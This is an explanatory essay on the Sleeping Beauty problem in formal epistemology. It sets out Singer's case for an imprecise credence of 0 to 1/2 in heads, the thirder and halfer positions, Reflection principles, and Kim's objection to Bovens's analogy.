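# Daniel J. Singer's argument that Sleeping Beauty's credence should be imprecise

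## Why do philosophers disagree about Sleeping Beauty, and what is an imprecise credence?

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle about rational belief. Beauty, the subject of an experiment, wakes without knowing what day it is and has to decide how confident to be that a fair coin landed heads. Philosophers call this confidence a credence and measure it from 0 (certain that a claim is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Most who have written about the problem think Beauty's credence in heads should be exactly 1/3 or exactly 1/2. Daniel J. Singer, in *Sleeping beauty should be imprecise* (2014), rejects both answers and argues that her evidence supports nothing more precise than the interval from 0 to 1/2.

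The puzzle came out of game theory, where economists were studying players with imperfect memory. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein included a version in a 1997 paper, gave reasons for two different answers and endorsed neither. Robert Stalnaker named the puzzle after learning of similar cases from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Philosophers took it up after an exchange between Adam Elga, who defended 1/3, and David Lewis, who defended 1/2. According to Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, most published positions are those of thirders, who answer 1/3, but a new defence of the halfers' answer, 1/2, appeared as recently as 2025.

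### The experiment

On Sunday, researchers explain the procedure to Beauty and put her to sleep. They toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday and then let her sleep through Tuesday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on both Monday and Tuesday. After the Monday waking, they give her a drug that erases her memory of it, so a Tuesday waking would feel exactly like a Monday one. When Beauty wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

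She knows that she is in one of three situations:

- Heads-Monday: the coin landed heads and it is Monday.
- Tails-Monday: the coin landed tails and it is Monday.
- Tails-Tuesday: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday are in the same possible world, meaning the same complete history of events. Beauty could know that entire history, including the coin toss, and still not know which day it is. A belief about where or when one is, such as "today is Monday", is called a self-locating belief. The hard part of the problem is deciding how such beliefs should affect our confidence in an ordinary claim like "the coin landed heads".

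### Elga's argument for 1/3

A simple argument for 1/3 is that if the researchers ran the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would be in runs where the coin lands heads. In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, Elga (2000) mentions this argument but bases his own on a single run, asking what Beauty would believe if she learned a little more.

Suppose first that she learned that the coin landed tails. She would then be in Tails-Monday or Tails-Tuesday, which feel the same to her and belong to the same possible world. Elga holds that such situations deserve equal credence, a rule known as the restricted indifference principle. The standard way to update on evidence is conditionalisation, which rules out the situations the evidence excludes and keeps the ratios between her credences in the rest. Learning "tails" excludes only Heads-Monday, so if her credences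 in the two tails situations are equal afterwards, they must have been equal before.

Suppose instead that she learned that it is Monday. The researchers do not need the result of the toss until Monday night, so they could just as well toss the coin then, and Elga thinks that this change of schedule should make no difference to Beauty's credence. But in that case she is awake on Monday, thinking about a fair coin that nobody has tossed yet, and her credence in heads should surely be 1/2. Heads-Monday and Tails-Monday would then be equal, and by the same reasoning about ratios they must have been equal before she learned the day. In symbols, where P is Beauty's credence on waking:

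P(Heads-Monday) = P(Tails-Monday) = P(Tails-Tuesday) = 1/3.

The coin landed heads in only one of the three, so her credence in heads is 1/3.

The conclusion of Elga's argument becomes harder to accept as the number of wakings grows. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2007) imagines that tails would bring a million further wakings after Monday. By Elga's steps, Beauty should then have a credence of 1/1,000,002 in heads, merely because she is awake. Bostrom raises the same worry with a case from cosmology, in which physicists are about to test two theories that differ in how many observers the universe contains. Someone who reasoned like a thirder could tell them that the experiment is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is about a trillion times likelier. A thirder might answer that Beauty's own wakings are a special case, but that doesn't address the first example,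 where all the wakings are hers.

### Lewis's argument for 1/2

Lewis replied to Elga in 2001, accepting that the two tails situations deserve equal credence but rejecting the claim about Monday. He argued that only new, relevant evidence can change a rational credence, and that Beauty gets none by waking up, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake at least once however the coin landed. Her credence in heads therefore stays at 1/2. She divides the other 1/2 equally between Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday, giving each 1/4.

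A problem arises when the researchers tell Beauty that it is Monday, which rules out Tails-Tuesday. Her credence was 1/2 in Heads-Monday and 1/4 in Tails-Monday, and conditionalisation preserves this two-to-one ratio, so her credence in heads rises to 2/3. If the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, she is now 2/3 confident that a fair coin that has not yet been tossed will land heads.

Lewis accepted the consequence. He thought that Beauty, on learning that it is Monday, gets evidence about the future, "namely that she is not now in it". Bostrom finds this hard to reconcile with Lewis's starting point. He asks why a fact about Beauty's place in time can bear on the coin when she learns that it is Monday, but not when she wakes and learns that she is somewhere in the two days of the experiment. Lewis gave no reason for treating the cases differently. Bostrom also makes the consequence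 harder to accept by replacing the single toss with ten. If all ten land heads, the experiment ends after Monday, and otherwise Beauty wakes on about a million more days. The chance of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, yet on Lewis's reasoning, Beauty should be more than 99 percent confident that all ten tosses land heads once she knows that it is Monday.

Ackermans gives another argument against Lewis's position, using a variant in which Beauty has a lucid dream before she would wake on Monday and another before she would wake on Tuesday. While she dreams, she has learned nothing relevant to the coin since Sunday, so her credence in heads is still 1/2. She does not know which day it is, so part of that 1/2 belongs to the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday. When the researchers wake her, she can rule out that possibility, so her credence in heads falls below 1/2. It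 falls to exactly 1/3 if she gave each of the four combinations of coin and day a credence of 1/4 during the dream. A follower of Lewis can object that the original Beauty has no such dreams, or does not reason in them. Ackermans objects that this reply makes the rational answer depend on what happened in her sleep.

Double halfers keep Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 even after she learns that it is Monday. In some versions of the view, evidence changes her credence in heads only when it rules out a whole possible world, and "it is Monday" does not rule one out. Bostrom also arrives at 1/2 both before and after she learns the day. He argues that Beauty is in a new situation once she knows the day, and that her earlier credences do not carry over to it by simple conditionalisation.

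### Reflection

Halfers have long had another weapon against 1/3, the Reflection Principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. The idea is to defer now to the credence one knows one will have later. Someone who is certain that tomorrow, after a rational change of mind, she will have credence 0.8 in rain should have credence 0.8 already. Bostrom gives the simplest formula:

P_now(X | P_later(X) = x) = x.

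In words: on the supposition that one's later credence in X will be x, one's present credence in X should be x.

On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, because she knows that the coin is fair. If the thirder is right, she also knows on Sunday that her credence will be 1/3 on Monday. Reflection would then require a credence of 1/3 on Sunday, which nobody accepts. The usual exceptions to Reflection, memory loss and new information, do not obviously apply. Elga points out that on Monday morning the drug has not yet affected her memory and she has learned nothing that rules out a possible world. He concludes that Reflection fails here. In his account, her credence changes because her position in time is now relevant to whether the coin landed heads. On waking, she thinks it is 2/3 likely to be Monday and 1/3 likely to be Tuesday. Her credence in heads should be 1/2 if it is Monday and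 0 if it is Tuesday, so the weighted average is 1/3.

Other philosophers doubt that the thirder violates any version of Reflection worth keeping. Conitzer (2015), in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, objects to considering Monday on its own when Beauty cannot tell it from Tuesday. Bostrom observes that nobody should follow Reflection when forgetting occurs or is suspected. For example, a man who spent today in a sunny garden should not become unsure whether it rained today just because he will have forgotten in a year. On Monday, Beauty has not lost any memories, but she cannot rule out that she has.

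Lewis's answer also conflicts with the principle. Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will be 2/3 once the researchers tell her that it is Monday, but her credence on Sunday is still 1/2. Conitzer considers this arguably worse than the thirder's violation, because at the later time she knows exactly what day it is. He cites Kai Draper and Joel Pust, who showed that it exposes her to a guaranteed loss. On Sunday she would pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin lands tails, and on Monday she would pay about 67 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it lands heads, so she would spend about $1.17 to win exactly $1.

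The double halfer escapes both problems in the original experiment, but Conitzer found a variant in which the version of the view that counts only whole possible worlds does badly. The researchers toss two fair coins and wake Beauty on both days, again with memory loss in between. They show her the first coin on Monday and the second on Tuesday, without telling her which one she is seeing. She sees heads. Seeing one fair coin seems to give her no evidence about whether the two coins match, so her credence that they do should be 1/2. But seeing heads rules out only the world in which both coins landed tails. The coins match in one of the three equally likely worlds that remain, so this version gives 1/3. It would also give 1/3 if she saw tails, so she could have predicted the change on Sunday.

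Reflection, then, does not settle the disagreement. Thirders and halfers start from the same fair coin and the same schedule, but they reach different numbers because they add different principles about how to use this information. This leaves open the possibility that the evidence does not fix a number at all. Reflection does not require a number either, since van Fraassen (1995) reformulated the principle so that it would also apply to vague opinion.

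### Credences that are not single numbers

An urn contains ninety marbles. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone is about to draw one at random. A credence of 1/3 in red is easy to justify. The evidence allows any credence in blue from 0 (if no marbles are blue) to 2/3 (if sixty are).

An imprecise credence can represent this situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses the same urn to explain the idea. Instead of a single probability function that assigns one number to every claim, a person has a set of such functions, called her representor. The set is like a committee whose members each hold precise opinions. They all give red a probability of 1/3, but they disagree about blue. The person's credence in blue is the set of all their numbers, the lowest of which is 0 and the highest 2/3. She has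 a definite opinion wherever the members all agree, for example that blue is at most twice as likely as red, but she leaves open whether blue is more likely than red.

When new evidence arrives, each function updates separately by conditionalisation, and any function that gave the evidence probability 0 drops out. Suppose she learns that the marble is not yellow. Three of the functions change as follows.

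| Blue marbles assumed | Before: red, blue | After "not yellow": red, blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 30 | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| 60 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 2/3 |

Her credence in red was precise and is now the interval from 1/3 to 1. Good evidence has made it imprecise, because what the evidence implies about red depends on the unknown mixture. The interval for blue still runs from 0 to 2/3, although nearly every function in the set now gives blue a different value. The upper and lower values therefore leave out how each function's value for one claim is paired with its value for another, and updating depends on that pairing.

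James M. Joyce, one of the main defenders of imprecise credence, would not settle on 1/3 for blue just because nothing favours blue over yellow. He distinguishes the balance of evidence from its weight. For example, suppose someone has watched one coin through a hundred tosses, about half of them heads, while another coin comes from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias. The evidence is balanced between heads and tails in both cases, but there is much of it only for the first coin. Assigning 1/2 to both would hide this difference. On Joyce's view, the right credence in heads is 1/2 for the tested coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the factory coin, because choosing 1/2 for the factory coin would mean claiming knowledge of its tendencies that one does not have. In a passage quoted in Carr's *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* (2019), Joyce complains that precise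 credences "always commit a believer to extremely definite beliefs about repeated events".

Defenders of precise credence can reply that the difference lies in how the two credences respond to new evidence. One more toss of the tested coin should hardly change anyone's credence, while the first toss of the factory coin should change it a good deal. This is a fair reply about how credences represent evidence, but it does not explain why it seems reasonable to prefer a bet on the tested coin, which Joyce's side thinks also needs explaining.

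Singer's argument about Beauty needs the strong claim that a rational person must have an imprecise credence when her evidence is thin, not just the weaker claim that she may. Carr rejects the strong claim because she thinks unclear evidence calls at most for uncertainty about which precise credence to have. Philosophers also disagree about indifference and about betting with imprecise credences, and these disputes bear on whether Beauty could narrow an interval to one number.

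The factory coin is an imperfect model of Beauty's situation, because she knows that her coin is fair and has a precise credence of 1/2 in heads on Sunday. If her credence is imprecise when she wakes, the wakings and the memory loss must be the cause.

In *Reflections on Sleeping Beauty* (2002), Frank Arntzenius had already argued that Beauty should have no definite degree of belief in heads. Part of his reason was that the drug in the experiment threatens her with memory loss, while the ordinary rules for updating credences over time suit people whose memories are safe. He also saw that the bets she ought to accept depend on her theory of rational choice as well as her credence, so those bets alone can't tell us what her credence should be.

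Suppose that at every waking a bookmaker offers Beauty a ticket worth a dollar if the coin landed heads. If it landed tails, she gets the offer twice. A causal decision theorist considers only what her present choice causes, so with credence 1/3 in heads she would pay up to 33 cents. An evidential decision theorist also treats her choice as a sign of what she does at the other waking, so she counts the loss twice if the coin landed tails. With credence 1/2 in heads, she too would pay up to 33 cents. The bookmaker therefore cannot tell from the price whether Beauty is a thirder or a halfer. Arntzenius concluded that Beauty has no definite credence for the bets to reveal, but he did not propose an interval instead.

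## How does Singer reach the interval from 0 to 1/2?

When Beauty wakes, she knows that the coin is fair but has no idea what day it is. Singer argues that this makes her evidence too incomplete to support a precise credence in heads. To show how uncertainty about the day could affect her credence in heads even though the coin is fair, he uses the philosopher Luc Bovens's variant of the problem, in which Beauty learns the rules of the experiment only after she wakes. Singer argues that her credence in heads should be the whole interval from 0 to 1/2, both in that variant and in Elga's original problem.

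### Bovens's version

Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, starts from a puzzle that van Fraassen published in 1981. Judy Benjamin, a soldier, is lost in an area with a Red half and a Blue half. Each half contains a Headquarters quadrant and a Second Company quadrant, and Judy thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the four. A fully reliable source then tells her that if she is in Red, the chance she is in the Headquarters quadrant is q, where q is above 1/2. The puzzle is how confident she should now be that she is in Blue.

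If q is 3/4, the message rules out no quadrant, so ordinary conditionalisation has nothing to remove. Douven and Romeijn (2011) say in *A New Resolution of the Judy Benjamin Problem* that philosophers have generally taken the puzzle to show that some rational changes of belief do not fit conditionalisation, or even Richard Jeffrey's extension of it to uncertain evidence. Bovens avoids this difficulty by setting q at 1. Judy then learns that she is not in the Second Company quadrant of Red. The other three quadrants are still equally likely, so her credence in Red falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

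Beauty's case has the same structure if heads corresponds to Red, tails to Blue, Monday to Headquarters and Tuesday to Second Company. In Bovens's version, she wakes knowing that there is a fair coin but not what it has to do with her being awake. She then learns that heads means waking on Monday only and tails means waking on both days. Since she is awake, she can rule out Heads-Tuesday, which leaves Heads-Monday, Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday, as in the original problem.

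Bovens concluded that the answer to both puzzles is 1/3. Bovens and Ferreira (2010), in *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, soon found an error in how his argument treats the source of the information, but Singer objects to the credences Bovens has Beauty start with. Judy begins with equal credence in the four quadrants as part of the puzzle's setup. To reach 1/3 for Beauty, Bovens has to assume that she begins with equal credence in the four combinations of coin result and day. The coin's fairness justifies treating heads and tails equally, but nothing similar justifies treating Monday and Tuesday equally.

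### The calculation

One can reconstruct the calculation behind Singer's interval in a few steps. Let p be Beauty's credence that it is Monday, after she has woken but before she learns the rules. She knows of no connection between the coin and the day, so she divides her credence in each day equally between heads and tails:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | p/2 | (1 − p)/2 |
| Tails | p/2 | (1 − p)/2 |

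Whatever p is, her credence in heads at this point is 1/2. The rules then exclude the combination of heads and Tuesday. The remaining three credences add up to (1 + p)/2, and she divides each of them by this total so that they add up to 1 again. Her new credence in heads is:

P(heads) = (p/2) ÷ ((1 + p)/2) = p/(1 + p).

If p is 1/2, her credence in heads is 1/3, as Bovens thought. If p is 1, she was already certain that it was Monday, so the rules exclude only possibilities she had already ruled out, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. If p is 0, she was certain that it was Tuesday. She now knows that she would have slept through Tuesday if the coin had landed heads, so her credence in heads falls to 0. As p rises from 0 to 1, her credence in heads takes every value from 0 to 1/2.

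Beauty has no calendar, and waking feels the same on either day, so her evidence does not favour any value of p. Someone who agrees with Joyce about the factory coin, whose bias could be anything, will treat the day the same way and keep every value of p from 0 to 1. Beauty's representor then contains a probability function for each value. Before she learns the rules, these functions disagree about the day but all give heads 1/2, and afterwards they disagree about heads too. The credence in red became imprecise in the same way in the urn example.

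The interval is this wide only because Beauty knows nothing about which day it is. Suppose some clue, such as how hungry she feels, narrowed her credence in Monday to between 2/5 and 3/5. After she learned the rules, her credence in heads would then range only from 2/7 to 3/8.

On Singer's account, learning how the experiment works makes Beauty less definite about a fair coin, which may seem odd. In *Vague expectation value loss* (2006), van Fraassen describes a general difficulty of this kind. When someone with imprecise credences updates them, news that seems irrelevant can undo expectations she held explicitly. He suggests that vague opinions need a more complex model if they are to be stable. Singer's case is easier to defend than many others because the rules of the experiment are relevant to the coin. They connect the coin to the day, and once Beauty knows this, her ignorance of the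 day becomes ignorance about the coin.

### From Bovens's version to Elga's

Singer next claims that once Beauty is awake and knows the rules, she should have the same credence in heads in both versions. By then she seems to have the same evidence in each. She knows that the coin is fair and how it determines her wakings, but not what day it is. The difference is that she learned the rules before waking in Elga's version and after waking in Bovens's. The order in which someone learns two facts does not usually matter. For example, someone who learns that a hidden card is red and then that it is a king should end up with the same beliefs as someone who learns these facts in the opposite order.

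Bovens's version is useful because updating is harder in the original. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that it is Sunday, so her credence in "today is Monday" is 0. Conditionalisation can never raise a credence of 0, so she can't use it alone to work out what to believe when she wakes. She needs another rule for keeping track of time, and philosophers disagree about what that rule is. In Bovens's version, she is already awake and unsure of the day when she gets the crucial information, so conditionalisation is enough.

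The interval does not depend entirely on this analogy, which critics have attacked. Ackermans's lucid dream case, published twelve years after Singer's paper, leads to the same formula. In that case, Beauty knows the rules all along and learns that she is awake. Ackermans got 1/3 by assuming that Monday and Tuesday seemed equally likely to her during the dream. If her credence in Monday is p instead, her credence in heads on waking becomes p/(1 + p). If nothing in the dream indicates what p should be, she has Singer's interval.

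Elga's own reasoning also provides a shortcut to the interval. His weighted average makes Beauty's credence in heads half her credence that it is Monday, which he put at 2/3. If her credence in Monday could instead be anything from 0 to 1, the same average gives 0 to 1/2 for heads. A follower of Lewis will not accept this shortcut, because he denies that her credence in heads should be 1/2 if it is Monday. Singer's analogy provides an argument for that premise, since in Bovens's version it follows from the fairness of the coin and her ignorance of any link between coin and day.

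### What the interval contains

Trpin (2014), in *Why Credences Cannot Be Imprecise*, rejects Singer's conclusion but reproduces the table in which Singer sets out Beauty's credences. Her representor contains one function for each value of x from 0 to 1/2:

| | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | x | 0 |
| Tails | x | 1 − 2x |

Here x is p/(1 + p) from the earlier calculation. The following table gives four of these functions and the effect on each of telling Beauty either that it is Monday or that the coin landed tails.

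| Heads-Monday | Tails-Monday | Tails-Tuesday | Heads, after learning "Monday" | Monday, after learning "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | undefined | 0 |
| 1/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

If Beauty learns that it is Monday, her credence in heads becomes exactly 1/2, because every function assigns equal probability to Heads-Monday and Tails-Monday. The function in the first row gives Monday a probability of 0, so learning that it is Monday rules that function out. Singer therefore agrees with thirders and double halfers about what her credence should be once she knows it is Monday. If the researchers have not yet tossed the coin, her credence that it will land heads is 1/2, whereas Lewis held that it should be 2/3.

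If she learns instead that the coin landed tails, her credence that it is Monday could be anything from 0 to 1. Elga's restricted indifference principle would require it to be exactly 1/2. Her initial credences in Tails-Monday and Tails-Tuesday would then have to be equal, so x would equal 1 − 2x, leaving only the thirder's function, with x = 1/3. Singer rejects the principle, so that function remains one of many.

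Lewis's function is not in the set, because it makes Heads-Monday twice as likely as Tails-Monday, and Singer's functions always give the two the same probability. The only function in the set that gives heads 1/2 (the last row of the table) gives Tuesday a probability of 0, but no halfer thinks that Beauty should be certain that it is Monday. Trpin writes that Singer's approach covers both traditional answers, but it includes only the halfers' credence in heads, not the opinions about the day that they combine with it.

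Beauty still has definite opinions on the points where all the functions agree. For example, she is sure that heads is no more likely than tails, and that Heads-Monday is exactly as likely as Tails-Monday. She has no opinion about whether Monday is more likely than Tuesday, or whether the probability of heads is above or below 1/3.

### Thirder and halfer intuitions

Singer says that his answer accounts for many of the intuitions behind the traditional ones. How well does it do?

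Singer's proposal fits the thirder position fairly well. It keeps Elga's claim that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 once she learns that it is Monday, and it allows 1/3 before then. But it does not explain why 1/3 should seem better than 1/10, which the interval also allows. A thirder could appeal to the long-run frequency of wakings that follow heads. Singer's paper, *Sleeping beauty should be imprecise*, cites Joel Pust's reply to a similar argument from objective probabilities to Beauty's credence. Pust argued in 2011 that such reasoning supports 1/2 just as well as 1/3. If he is right, the frequency can't settle the matter in the thirder's favor.

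Singer's view preserves less of the halfer position. Lewis held that waking gives Beauty no reason to change her credence in heads, but on Singer's view it changes from exactly 1/2 to an interval with 1/2 at the top. Singer can say that her evidence doesn't rule out 1/2, and that this is why halfers find it natural to stay there. But Lewis thought her evidence required 1/2, and Singer has to say that losing track of the day is enough to remove that requirement.

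Singer's method gives more moderate results than either traditional answer in the extreme cases that Bostrom describes. Suppose again that tails would bring a million further wakings after Monday. Let p be Beauty's credence in Monday before she learns the rules, with the remaining 1 − p spread over the later days. Heads would exclude every later day, so the calculation still gives p/(1 + p), and the interval still runs from 0 to 1/2. Unlike on the thirder's view, Beauty does not end up almost certain of tails.

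In Bostrom's ten-toss case, Lewis's reasoning made Beauty almost certain of ten heads in a row once she knew the day. Singer's method gives an interval from 0 to 1/1,024 when she wakes and exactly 1/1,024 when she learns the day. These results are much easier to accept. But Beauty's credence in heads is the same whether tails brings one extra waking or a million, and many thirders will think that a difference that large should affect her credence.

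### A weaker Reflection Principle

On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, and she knows that when she wakes it will be the interval from 0 to 1/2. The strict form of Reflection would require her to have that interval as her credence already on Sunday, so Singer's answer conflicts with it, as the thirder's does.

*Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) defends a less strict form, the General Reflection Principle. It requires only that a person's present opinion about an event lie within the range of opinions she might come to have about it later. Van Fraassen's example is a weather forecaster who announces in the evening that there is a 50 percent chance of rain. He will revise this figure overnight as new data arrive, but his own procedures guarantee that the morning figure will be below 20 percent whatever the data are. Something is wrong with the evening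 forecast, even though nobody knows yet whether it will rain. If the morning figure could have come out on either side of 50 percent, the evening forecast would be fine.

A thirder violates even the weaker principle, because her range of possible later opinions is the single number 1/3, which excludes her Sunday credence of 1/2. Singer's Beauty satisfies it, because her range runs from 0 to 1/2 and her Sunday credence is at its upper end. The function that produces this upper end gives Monday a probability of 1, which may seem too extreme for a rational person to include, but the range would include 1/2 even without it. The other functions come arbitrarily close to 1/2, and van Fraassen defines the range to include its limits.

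She passes only narrowly, though. On Sunday, every function in her representor gives heads 1/2. When she wakes, one still does and all the others give it less. Van Fraassen complained that the forecaster's procedures produced "a deficiency in one definite direction", and something similar seems to be true of Beauty, whose credence can spread only downwards. Singer could reply that the functions together represent one opinion, not separate forecasts, one of which she will end up making, and that this opinion does not put heads definitely below 1/2. This gives him some advantage over the thirder, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks that Beauty should not be able to foresee any shift at all.

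## Does Bovens's version really match the original problem?

By the time Singer used Bovens's version, Bovens had withdrawn the argument he built on it. The error that Bovens and Ferreira found in that argument matters for Singer's argument too, because his Beauty also learns the rules from someone after she wakes. Kim (2021), in *Limitation of analogy in the Sleeping Beauty debate*, went further and argued that Bovens's version leaves out details that Beauty's credence in heads depends on.

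### Updating on being told something

Bovens had Judy and Beauty update only on the content of a message. But someone who receives a message also learns that she got this one rather than another she might have got. Bovens and Ferreira, following a 1985 paper by Glenn Shafer, hold that she should update on this as well as on the content. What she can infer from getting the message depends on the protocol, the rule that fixes which pieces of information she could have received.

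Judy's source tells her, in effect, that she is not in the Second Company quadrant of Red. How this should change her credence in Red depends on how the source chose what to tell her. If its only job was to check that one quadrant, the message simply excludes it, and her credence in Red falls from 1/2 to 1/3, as Bovens said. But the source might instead always name one of the two Red quadrants as a place where she is not. It would then have to name the Second Company quadrant if she is in the Headquarters quadrant of Red, but would pick one of the two at random if she is in Blue. This message is therefore twice as likely if she is in the Headquarters quadrant of Red as it is if she is in either given quadrant of Blue. Her credences in those three quadrants become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so her credence in Red is still 1/2.

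Bovens and Ferreira's own example is the Monty Hall problem. A car is behind one of three doors, X, Y and Z, and there are goats behind the other two. A contestant picks X. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other doors to show her a goat and asks whether she wants to switch. Suppose he opens Y. If she updates only on the fact that there is a goat behind Y, the car seems equally likely to be behind X or Z. But if the car is behind Z, the host had to open Y, whereas if it is behind X, he could have opened either door. Let q be the chance that he opens Y when the car is behind X. Then:

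P(car behind X) = (1/3 × q) ÷ (1/3 × q + 1/3) = q/(1 + q).

The usual answer, 1/3, assumes he picks at random, so q is 1/2. If he opens Y whenever he can, q is 1 and her credence in X should be 1/2. If he opens Y only when he has to, q is 0 and the car is certainly behind Z. A contestant who has no idea how he chooses, and who agrees with Joyce about the factory coin, will have a credence in X that spans 0 to 1/2.

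The formula and the interval are the same as Singer's, with q in place of p. Singer does not use this example, and his p is a credence about the day, whereas q describes a host's habits. But the example is a familiar case in which not knowing a rule could produce the same interval.

Bovens and Ferreira used Monty Hall to separate the two puzzles that Bovens had joined. Kim notes that they also found an important structural difference between Bovens's version and Elga's. One difference that bears on protocols is that nobody has to tell Elga's Beauty anything when she wakes, while Bovens's Beauty does not know what else the person who tells her the rules might have said.

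### Kim's objection

In Bovens's version, Beauty learns a rule for tails (the researchers wake her on both days) and a rule for heads (they wake her on Monday only). Singer treats the rule for heads as equivalent to the claim that she is in Heads-Monday, Tails-Monday or Tails-Tuesday, so that learning it excludes only the combination of heads and Tuesday. Kim objects that Beauty could treat the rule and the claim as the same only if she were already certain that they were equivalent, and she has no reason to be. Suppose the coin landed heads, it is Monday, and the researchers will wake her again tomorrow. She is then in Heads-Monday, but the rule for heads is false. Learning the rule therefore also excludes this case, which she had counted as part of Heads-Monday.

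Singer also overlooks the effect of the rule for tails. Before Beauty hears it, she has to allow that after tails the researchers might wake her on only one day. The rule excludes those possibilities but none in which the coin landed heads, so it makes heads more likely.

To work out where her credence ends up, one needs to know how likely she thought each waking schedule was before she heard the rules. There are three possible schedules: Monday only, Tuesday only and both days. She knows of no connection between the schedule and the coin, so she gives each schedule the same credence with heads as with tails. Let a be her credence that the coin landed heads and the researchers wake her on Monday only. Let b be her credence that it landed tails and they wake her on both days. Once she knows both rules, these are the only possibilities left, so:

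P(heads) = a/(a + b).

Her credence in heads is 1/2 if a and b are equal and 1/3 if b is twice a. If nothing constrains a and b, her credence can be anything from 0 to 1.

The following table shows two ways to fill in the missing credences. On the left, Beauty gives the three schedules equal credence. On the right, she gives equal credence to each waking, so the schedule with two wakings gets twice as much as each of the others.

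| Beauty's credence in | Equal schedules | Equal wakings |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, woken on Monday only (a) | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Heads, woken on Tuesday only | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| Heads, woken on both days (equal to b) | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| Heads-Monday, before either rule | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Heads, after the rule for tails | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| Heads, after both rules | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Both versions of Beauty start with a credence of 1/4 in each of the four combinations of coin and day, if she divides the two-day schedule equally between its days. Singer's method would therefore give them the same final credence in heads, 1/3. But their final credences differ, because the four combinations leave out what each of them thought about the schedules.

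The two columns also correspond to the two sides of the original dispute. If we divide the credences between the days in the same way, the left column gives Lewis's credences of 1/2 in Heads-Monday and 1/4 in each tails situation, and the right column gives Elga's 1/3 in each situation. Halfers and thirders disagree about whether being awake makes the schedule with more wakings likelier, and Beauty needs to settle that before she can fill in a and b.

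Kim argues that any way of completing the description of Bovens's version will either fail to require a credence of 0 to 1/2 or make the version unlike Elga's. To get exactly Singer's interval from a/(a + b), Beauty would have to allow every ratio in which b is at least as large as a, and no others. Bovens's story doesn't require this. One could add evidence about the schedules that would require it, but nothing in Elga's version would correspond to that evidence, because his Beauty never has to guess the schedule.

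This is a serious objection to Singer's use of the analogy, but it does not show that Beauty should have different credences in the two versions. Ackermans appeals to the principle that two people with the same relevant evidence may have the same credences, however they got that evidence, so Singer could still be right that the two versions deserve the same answer. But Singer wanted to find the answer in Bovens's version first and then apply it to Elga's, and the values of a and b are as disputed as the answer to Elga's version.

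Kim thanks Singer for comments on the paper, but Singer appears not to have published a reply. The exchange has attracted little attention. A university's record of Kim's paper lists no citations in Web of Science or Scopus, although Ackermans cited it in 2026 among objections to earlier arguments by analogy.

### The trouble with altered versions

Kim suspects that any attempt to solve the problem by analogy will run into similar trouble. In *Sleeping Beauty's credences* (2016), Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues also stressed how hard it is to show that an altered version matches the original.

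Cian Dorr's 2002 argument for 1/3 is an example. In his variant, the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but after heads they use a weaker drug, so that on Tuesday her memory of Monday returns after a minute. If a minute passes and no memory returns, she can rule out the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday, and her situation then looks like the original. Darren Bradley objected that Dorr's Beauty could have learned that the coin had landed heads and it was Tuesday. The original Beauty could never learn this, because she would be asleep.

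Even small differences in the drug's schedule can matter, depending on how one thinks Beauty should update. Wolfgang Schwarz, a halfer, proposed in 2025 that on Sunday she should choose the way of updating that makes her later credences as accurate as possible on average. The average covers every occasion on which she will next update from her Sunday beliefs. Ackermans applied this rule to three published descriptions of the experiment:

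| Description | When Beauty loses her memory | Credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | Monday night, only after tails | 1/2 |
| Lewis | Monday night, however the coin landed | 1/3 |
| Elga | After every waking | 3/7 |

In Lewis's description, Beauty forgets Monday even if the coin landed heads, so on Wednesday she has to update from her Sunday beliefs again. The average for heads then covers two occasions, so her Monday credence gets half the weight it had before. Each of the two wakings after tails already has half weight, so all three wakings count equally and the answer is 1/3.

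Ackermans reasonably counts these changes against Schwarz's rule, since what Beauty remembers on Wednesday should not affect what she believes on Monday. Deciding whether two versions match therefore requires both a list of their differences and a view about which ones are relevant. Philosophers who disagree about the original problem are likely to disagree about relevance too.

### Can Singer do without the analogy?

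The shortcut to Singer's interval through Elga's reasoning uses only the original version. It assumes that when Beauty wakes, her credence in heads should be 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday, and that her evidence does not determine how likely it is to be Monday. It does not use Kim's a and b, because Beauty has known the schedule since Sunday.

This is Elga's argument without the restricted indifference principle, but giving up that principle is not enough to produce the interval. A follower of Lewis could give it up too and keep Beauty's credence in heads at exactly 1/2. Her credence in Tails-Monday would then be the interval from 0 to 1/2, with the rest of her credence in tails going to Tails-Tuesday. If she learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads would become the interval from 1/2 to 1. Singer therefore needs a reason to prefer the claim about Monday to Lewis's claim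 that waking should not change her credence in heads. Bovens's version cannot provide one, because in that version Beauty ends up with Lewis's credences if she starts with equal credence in each schedule.

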